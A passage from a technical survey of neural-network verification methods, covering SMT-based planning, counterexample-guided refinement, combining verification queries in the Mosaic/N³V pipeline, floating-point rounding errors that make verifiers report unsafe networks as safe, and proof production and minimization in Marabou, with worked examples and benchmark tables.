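1. The SMT solver finds a sequence of actions that satisfies all the ordinary constraints. For each action with a network, it proposes a state before the action and a state after it.
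2. The planner looks for settings with which the network really turns the first state into the second. It starts from zero and adjusts the settings by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed.
3. If the network's result is close enough to the proposed state, the planner checks that the settings are permitted and that the remaining actions still lead to the goal.
4. If any of this fails, the planner blocks the proposal and the SMT solver looks for another. When no proposals remain, the planner allows one more action.

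The planner runs the network but never formally analyzes it, so the type of activation function hardly matters. It solved 12 test problems in 5 to 16 seconds each, whether the networks used ReLU or sigmoid functions. RAINER solved none of them within seven and a half days. The planner's running time grew in proportion to the number of hidden layers, which ranged from 2 to 12.

Readers can infer little about the quality of the plans from these times. Heesch and colleagues ignored how accurately the networks predicted the effects of actions, and they relaxed the tolerance for a match and the limits on the settings to make the results comparable.

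According to Heesch and colleagues, every plan the planner returns is correct, but it may miss a plan that exists. Gradient descent can get stuck before it finds suitable settings, and the planner then blocks a proposal that would have worked. In safety verification, a plan that leads to a collision would reveal a real violation, but a failed search wouldn't prove that the network is safe.

Blocking single proposals has the same weakness as testing counterexamples one point at a time. For example, if x5 ≥ 0 is unsafe in the small network, a solver that has ruled out x5 = 0 at one input can propose x5 = 0.1 next.

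Heesch and colleagues reduce the number of network analyses by recording, during training, which quantities each action changes and by how much. Without this information, finding one five-action plan took 4,754 seconds instead of 6, and the two longest problems timed out. Recording only which quantities change was almost as effective as also recording the ranges of those changes. But information from training data can be incomplete, so using it can exclude valid plans.

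A reachability tool could supply ranges that are guaranteed correct. For the small network, the range from -3.5 to -0.5 excludes x5 ≥ 0 without any proposals. Mosaic already postpones the network analysis in a similar way, but it then sends the tool whole regions instead of single points, so it can prove safety.

### Refining only where the approximation fails

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) starts with a simplified model that allows more behaviour than the real system. If this model is safe, so is the system. If it isn't, the program checks whether the counterexample is real and, if not, makes the model more precise at the point that produced it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes this repeated tightening as a common way to reduce the computation that verification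 requires. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* applies the idea to networks that choose actions. A path to an unsafe state may be spurious because the network would never choose the actions it requires, and the method can handle such paths without an exact SMT check over the whole path.

*Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, applies CEGAR to star sets. The program first approximates every neuron without splitting any. If the output set contains an unsafe point, the program traces that point backwards through the network, looking at each step for a value that the real network would map to the value it just reached. If the trace reaches the input, the violation is real. If the trace fails at an approximated neuron, the program analyses that neuron exactly and recomputes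 everything after it.

On the small network, suppose that x5 ≥ -0.1 is unsafe. The triangle approximation allows x5 to reach 0, with x3 = 0 and x4 = 1, so the program has to trace this point:

1. The value x4 = 1 requires x1 + x2 - 1 = 1, so x1 + x2 must be 2.
2. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must then be at least 1, which makes x3 at least 1.
3. This contradicts x3 = 0, so the trace gets stuck at x4.

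The program now splits the star on x4 and leaves x3 approximate. x5 is at most -0.5 when x4 is on and at most -1 when x4 is off, so the network is safe. The program needs only two final stars, compared with three in an exact analysis.

The refined analysis is sound, like the approximate analysis it starts from. It is also complete for the five activation functions that Link covers, because in the worst case the program eventually analyses every neuron exactly.

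But fewer stars don't guarantee less work. The example required three safety checks, one before the refinement and two after it, plus a tracing step that needed a solver. An exact analysis would have required only three safety checks.

### Mixed results for refinement

Link compared the method with exact analysis on eight networks that keep a drone at a chosen altitude. Each network has 12 inputs, which could vary by up to 0.01 in either direction. Each run was limited to one hour. The number of checks includes safety checks and tracing steps.

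| Network | Hidden neurons | Exact analysis | With refinement | Checks, exact | Checks, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 48 | 13.1 s | 12.0 s | 25 | 17 |
| AC2 | 96 | 3.6 s | 7.9 s | 5 | 15 |
| AC3 | 192 | 159.4 s | 87.4 s | 81 | 11 |
| AC4 | 384 | no answer in 1 h | 1,555.6 s | not known | 19 |
| AC5 | 56 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s | 3 | 11 |
| AC6 | 112 | 5.3 s | 7.5 s | 1 | 12 |
| AC7 | 224 | 139.5 s | 314.3 s | 88 | 45 |
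| AC8 | 448 | 94.2 s | 286.7 s | 13 | 37 |

Refinement was faster for three networks and slower for the other five. It helped most with AC3 and AC4, where analyzing a few neurons exactly avoided a much longer search. AC5, AC6 and AC8 are unsafe, and the exact analysis found a violation after at most 13 checks, so refinement could save little.

A run with fewer checks can still take longer. On AC7, refinement halved the number of checks but took more than twice as long, because approximated neurons make the linear programs larger and each check slower. When inputs varied by up to 0.1, refinement didn't finish on any of the eight networks within an hour, whereas exact analysis finished on AC1.

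The comparison probably favours refinement slightly, because Link used the same drone networks to choose the best combination of settings. One setting speeds up the tracing of counterexamples by using unsatisfiable cores to decide how far back to jump, which reduced the number of tracing steps on AC7 from 572 to 48. All the implementations used exact fractions, which can become very long, and ran without parallel processing, so a faster implementation could change the result in either direction. Exact analysis would benefit more easily from additional processor cores, because refinement repeatedly discards and rebuilds parts of its search tree.

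Two smaller tests were also inconclusive. Link reports times for the ten inputs in a sonar classification task on which the exact and approximate analyses differed. Refinement was faster on only two of them, and on another it took 1,039 seconds instead of 7. For a thermostat controller, refinement was faster in three of four cases, but every run took less than half a second.

The refinement method doesn't appear to have a peer-reviewed publication. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, mentions CEGAR only as future work, and the 2025 article by Antal and colleagues covers the underlying exact and approximate analyses. The most similar published method is nnenum, which Link describes as replacing the first approximated step instead of searching for the one that caused the spurious counterexample.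 This requires no tracing, but it can split neurons unrelated to the counterexample.

### Which designs would work with grouping?

Mosaic's tiles don't overlap, so no tile's query lies within another's, and tiles can't directly reuse each other's conflicts. Shared conflicts could come from a parent query that covers all the tiles and all their unsafe outputs. In the five-case example, the parent would use the whole box and treat x5 as unsafe if it is at least 0, at most -3, or between -0.4 and -0.2. If x3 is off, x5 is always -1, so the parent query produces the conflict "x3 off", which is valid for both tiles and reduces their activation regions from five to four.

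The parent query takes more time than it saves in such a small example. It could be worthwhile with 19,000 tiles, although a parent with many unsafe outputs would produce fewer conflicts. A compromise would be to arrange the tiles in a tree, with a parent for each group of neighbouring tiles that have similar unsafe cases. Mosaic would also need a reachability tool that can use conflicts and still list every counterexample region. Conflicts wouldn't remove any regions from the list, because they exclude only neuron states that can't produce an unsafe output.

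Reusing cores could also reduce the number of analyses after retraining. Mosaic creates its queries from the specification alone, so an engineer who retrains a network can reuse the queries. The solver could then test each tile's old cores on the new network, as MUC-G4 does after compression. However, retraining may change the weights much more than rounding does, so fewer cores might remain valid.

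A guaranteed output range could remove some unsafe cases before Mosaic forms its tiles. In the five-case example, one exact analysis of the whole box excludes every case except x5 ≤ -3 for x1 > 0. A second analysis settles that case, for a total of six region computations. Grouping alone needs five, so computing the range first would help only if it eliminated entire tiles.

Refinement fits most easily because it takes place inside the reachability tool. It could work without changes on a safe tile, but on an unsafe tile it would have to continue after the first real violation, since Mosaic needs all the counterexample regions.

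The table compares the designs. "Untested" means that neither Mosaic's developers nor those of the other design report trying the combination.

| Design | What it reuses or avoids | When it is sound | Where it helps | Combination with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conflict reuse (Elsaleh and colleagues) | neuron states that an earlier query ruled out | same network, with inputs and unsafe outputs that lie within the old ones | regions that shrink or split | through a parent query; untested |
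| re-checked cores (Li and Li) | the search that found the cores | whenever the solver tests each core on the new network | rounded or pruned networks | after retraining; untested |
| networks as unknown functions (Heesch and colleagues) | formal analysis of the network | for plans it finds; a failed search proves nothing | long plans and networks whose weights are unknown | Mosaic already postpones the network; adding a guaranteed output range is untested |
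| refinement after a spurious counterexample (Link) | splits that the query doesn't need | for the five piecewise linear activation functions it covers | safe queries that need only a few splits | nnenum has a simpler form of refinement; Link's tracing is untested |

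## How far can a "verified" answer be trusted?

An engineer can check an "unsafe" verdict by running the network on the reported input. A "safe" verdict comes with no such evidence, so anyone relying on it must trust every program that contributed to it. For N³V, those programs are a SAT solver, an SMT solver, a reachability tool and the code that translates between them.

### What has to be correct

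The table lists errors that could make N³V report an unsafe network as safe.

| Part | Error that hides a violation |
|---|---|
| specification | it permits an action that can cause a collision, or omits situations that occur in practice |
| linear approximations | they exclude a point that satisfies the exact unsafe condition |
| enumeration (Mosaic's own code and PicoSAT) | it ends before finding every tile and every unsafe case |
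| arithmetic checks (Z3) | they reject a possible combination of atoms, or discard a region that contains a real violation |
| reachability analysis (nnenum) | it drops a star that contains reachable outputs |
| linear programs (GLPK, in nnenum's 2026 version) | the library reports that a solvable program has no solution |

An error that makes a tile or a set of unsafe outputs slightly too large does less harm. N³V does more work and may raise a false alarm, but it doesn't miss a violation. It is therefore safe for errors to enlarge these sets, but not to shrink them. Proposition 9 and Theorem 3 show that Mosaic loses no violation, but both assume exact real arithmetic.

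Some tools don't offer this guarantee. SobolBox, a participant in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs and can answer "unsat" if the samples are all outside the unsafe region. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Vibecheck's developers produced its code in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck's high score is good evidence that the code usually works, but it doesn't prove that any particular verdict is correct.

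### How rounding can hide a violation

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, the number 16,777,216 is exact, but 16,777,217 is not available and rounds down to 16,777,216. This is enough to produce a wrong proof. Consider a network with one hidden neuron and an input x between 0 and 1:

```
h = ReLU(x + 16777216)
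y = h - 16777216
```

In real arithmetic y equals x, so the unsafe condition y ≥ 0.5 holds for half of the inputs. A single-precision verifier computes the upper bound of h as 1 + 16,777,216, which rounds to 16,777,216. It then computes an upper bound of 0 for y and reports the network as safe.

Trained networks seldom contain such extreme constants, but a verifier adds up thousands of rounded products. Even a small total error matters if the true bound lies close to the unsafe region.

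The network also runs in floating point. In single precision, the example returns 0 for every input, so the "safe" verdict happens to be right for that implementation. In double precision, which has more digits, the network returns approximately x and the verdict is wrong. Running the network on sample inputs may not reveal the problem. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, compares sampled executions with its computed bounds to detect unsound results, but in this example a single-precision execution would agree with the faulty bound.

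### Rounding in the safe direction

Continuous constraint programming, a method for solving equations and inequalities over real numbers, has long used directed rounding to avoid such errors. The solver rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact value. In the example, the upper bound of h becomes 16,777,218, the next available number, which gives y an upper bound of 2. That bound is too high, but the verifier can no longer exclude y ≥ 0.5 by mistake.

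*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) applies this method in a solver called JET, which runs on CPUs and GPUs. JET treats the network's equations and the unsafe output condition as constraints on intervals. It computes output bounds from the inputs and uses the unsafe condition to narrow the values in earlier layers.

Working backwards can make up for some of the weakness of interval arithmetic. For the small network, forward intervals alone allow x5 to reach 1, so they don't exclude x5 ≥ 0. Adding this condition as a constraint leads to a contradiction:

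1. Since x5 = -x3 + x4 - 1 and x3 is never negative, x4 must be at least 1. Since x4 is at most 2, x3 can be at most 1.
2. If x4 is at least 1, then x1 + x2 is at least 2, so x2 is at least 1.
3. The first neuron's output x3 is then at least 1 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which raises the lower limit for x4 to 2.
4. This requires x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, but x3 is then 1.5, which exceeds its limit of 1.

If propagation doesn't settle a query, JET splits the input box in half along its widest range and continues with both parts. It also runs the network on the midpoint of each box to look for a counterexample. JET stops splitting boxes whose widest range is at most 10⁻⁶, and it returns "unknown" if any such box remains without a counterexample.

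Tsao and Talbot tested JET and four other verifiers on nine of the 100 SAT-ReLU problems from the 2025 competition, with five minutes per problem. They switched off the fast searches for counterexamples that many verifiers run first. The table counts the results:

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
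| NeuralSAT, either processor | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, ordinary processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, either processor | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong answers declared an unsafe network safe. α,β-CROWN made no errors on this benchmark with its competition settings, but those settings include a search for counterexamples. When that search succeeds, the verifier doesn't need its bounds, so a verifier with faulty bounds can still have a good competition record. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, although the experiment doesn't rule out other bugs.

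The results provide little evidence about whether JET itself is sound. Both of its answers were counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network, and it didn't prove any network safe. Directed rounding can also be slow. PyRAT uses it only on ordinary processors, where frequent changes of rounding mode slow it down so much that it solved only one problem. Its graphics-processor version relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that doesn't let programs control rounding.

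Rounding also affects Mosaic's exact SMT test. Z3's answer may be correct for the region and affine map it receives, but if nnenum calculated these in floating point, they can differ slightly from the network's real behaviour. Recalculating the map with exact fractions would remove this error, but it wouldn't recover a region that nnenum had already missed.

### Where two tiles meet

An SMT solver separates x1 ≤ 0 from x1 > 0 exactly, so every input belongs to exactly one side. Reachability tools usually work with closed sets, which include their boundaries, and their linear-programming libraries check constraints only to within small tolerances. A tool therefore needs a safe way to handle the strict inequality x1 > 0.

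Replacing the strict inequality x1 > 0 with x1 ≥ 0 is safe because this only enlarges the tile. The tool then analyses the boundary twice, which adds almost no computation. Replacing x1 > 0 with x1 ≥ 0.000001 would leave a narrow strip of inputs outside every tile, and the tool could miss a violation there.

The same rule applies to outputs. The small network's largest output is exactly -0.5, at the input (1, 2). If x5 > -0.5 is unsafe, the network is safe, but a tool that treats the condition as x5 ≥ -0.5 reports (1, 2) as a counterexample. Mosaic's exact test can reject this false alarm because it keeps the strict inequality. If the real condition is x5 ≥ -0.5 and the tool treats it as x5 > -0.5, the tool misses the violation at (1, 2), and no later step can recover it.

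Teuber and colleagues enlarge some regions when they split a linear approximation. For a split at v = 50, one case covers v > 50 - ε and the other covers v ≤ 50 + ε, where ε is a small number. They do this to merge splits that lie very close together, but the overlap is also conservative. It doesn't protect the tiles themselves, because Mosaic can use both inequalities as atoms, and the resulting tiles then meet exactly at 50 - ε and 50 + ε. Overlapping the finished tiles by a small margin would be more robust, though it would repeat a little analysis.

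The verification competition's earlier rules also allowed tolerances, accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the specification, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the unsafe region by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but the organizers no longer use it as evidence against a tool that answered "safe". They acknowledge that how borderline cases are classified still depends on rounding in their reference program.

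### Proofs that a small program can check

Developers can have a verifier produce a proof that a much simpler program checks, rather than make the whole verifier trustworthy. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this ability to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The proof is a tree that follows Marabou's case splits, and each leaf contains a list of multipliers that show that the leaf's linear constraints contradict each other. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever those constraints can't all hold.

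For the small network, let z3 and z4 be the inputs to the two ReLUs, and suppose that x5 ≥ 0 is unsafe. The equations are

```
E1:  z3 = 1 - 0.5*x1 + 0.5*x2
E2:  z4 = x1 + x2 - 1
E3:  x5 = -x3 + x4 - 1
```

A proof needs three leaves:

| Neuron states | Multipliers for E1, E2, E3 | Result | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| x4 off | 0, 0, 1 | x5 ≤ -1 | x5 ≥ 0 |
| x4 on, x3 on | -1, 1, 1 | x5 ≤ -0.5 | x5 ≥ 0 |
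| x4 on, x3 off | -2, 1, 0 | z4 ≤ -1 | z4 ≥ 0 |

In the second row, the checker subtracts E1 from the sum of E2 and E3. Since both neurons are on, x3 = z3 and x4 = z4, so the result is x5 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 - 3. With x1 at most 1 and x2 at most 2, x5 is at most -0.5. The checker only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and it confirms that every split covers both states of a neuron. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou found the multipliers.

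Producing proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average in tests on the ACAS Xu networks. Checking a proof usually took much less time than solving the original query. The main problem is the size of the proofs, because Marabou records a proof for every bound it derives from a ReLU during the search, including many it never needs.

### Making proofs smaller

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), presents a method to remove these unnecessary bounds. The method starts from each contradiction and traces which bounds the calculation used. In the first leaf above, x3 has a negative coefficient, so only its lower bound matters. If Marabou had also proved that x3 ≤ 2.5, the method could delete that proof.

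A further step removes bounds that matter too little. The first leaf derives x5 ≤ -1, although any negative upper bound would contradict x5 ≥ 0. The method can therefore give up bounds that together improve the result by less than 1. (The published algorithm also permits a total of exactly 1. This would leave x5 ≤ 0, which is no contradiction, so a correct checker would reject the proof.)

The next table shows results for 180 ACAS Xu queries, with limits of five hours and 16 GB of memory. The averages cover only queries that every version solved. The "global" version first tries to remove the bounds that depend on the most other bounds.

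| Method | Lists of multipliers per proof | Solving time | Checking time | Proved safe | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no minimization | 302,021 | 266 s | 66.4 s | 82 | 57 |
| tracing dependencies | 59,231 | 300 s | 8.7 s | 107 | 0 |
| also removing small contributions | 52,890 | 295 s | 7.8 s | 104 | 11 |
| global | 53,145 | 288 s | 8.2 s | 96 | 20 |

Tracing dependencies brought most of the benefit and produced the most proofs of safety, because it stopped Marabou from running out of memory. Across six benchmarks, the researchers report that their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but increased running time by 7% to 20%. But on a wine classifier, where proofs shrank by only 37%, every version that minimized proofs solved slightly fewer queries than the original.

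The proofs assume that the network computes with exact arithmetic, so they don't solve the problem with the single-precision network above. They also don't support abstract interpretation, the family of approximate set-based methods that many fast verifiers use. The experiments used Marabou's own checker, and Isac and colleagues leave checking bound-tightening proofs with a certified checker to future work. One ACAS Xu query sometimes failed the proof check and sometimes ran out of memory. They suspect the cause was numerical instability in Marabou, which is the kind of error the checker is meant to catch.

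Rounding is easier to avoid in the checker than in the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that solvers export their multipliers as fractions, which a checker can test with exact arithmetic. The solver can then round freely, because the checker rejects any proof that a rounding error has invalidated.

### What a certificate for a combined tool would need

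A certificate for Mosaic would need a proof that its queries cover the specification and a proof for each query. For the coverage proof, an SMT solver would have to show that this formula is unsatisfiable within the permitted ranges:

```
p  and  not q_l1  and  not q_l2  and  ...
```

A formula can describe the points that violate the specification p but belong to no query. If no point satisfies it, every violation of p belongs to at least one query. The formula doesn't contain the network, and SAT and SMT solvers already commonly produce proofs. Requiring a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable would expose a missing tile, a missing unsafe case or a gap at a boundary, whatever caused it. The proof would also have to justify the linear approximations, which requires reasoning about polynomials.

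Marabou can produce proofs for individual queries, but its proof format doesn't fit grouped queries well. The 2022 method assumes that all the conditions in a property must hold at once, with no alternatives. In the 2025 experiments, Isac and colleagues split each query of one image benchmark into nine, one for each possible misclassification. Doing the same for Mosaic would bring back the repeated analysis that grouping avoids. A better format would use one tree of neuron states per tile and give each leaf a separate list of multipliers for every unsafe case.

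Some leaves would also need nonlinear proofs. Where the linear query has a spurious counterexample, no list of multipliers can show a contradiction, so the certificate must include a proof that Z3 discarded the region correctly. The "safe" verdict for the advisory "do not climb" depends on regions discarded this way. The vehicle or aircraft model needs its own proof, which KeYmaera X provides, but the theorem that Teuber and colleagues use to connect it to the network assumes that the verifier is sound.

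Other researchers have developed parts of this design. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which describes work in progress, similarly divides a proof into one part showing that a simplified network is safe and another showing that it covers everything the original can do. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) treats splitting a problem and merging the results as formal proof steps. These steps could also connect the proofs for separate tiles.

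No published tool appears to supply both the coverage proof and a proof for every query. The published description of N³V mentions no certificates, so its "safe" verdicts depend on every program in the chain being correct.
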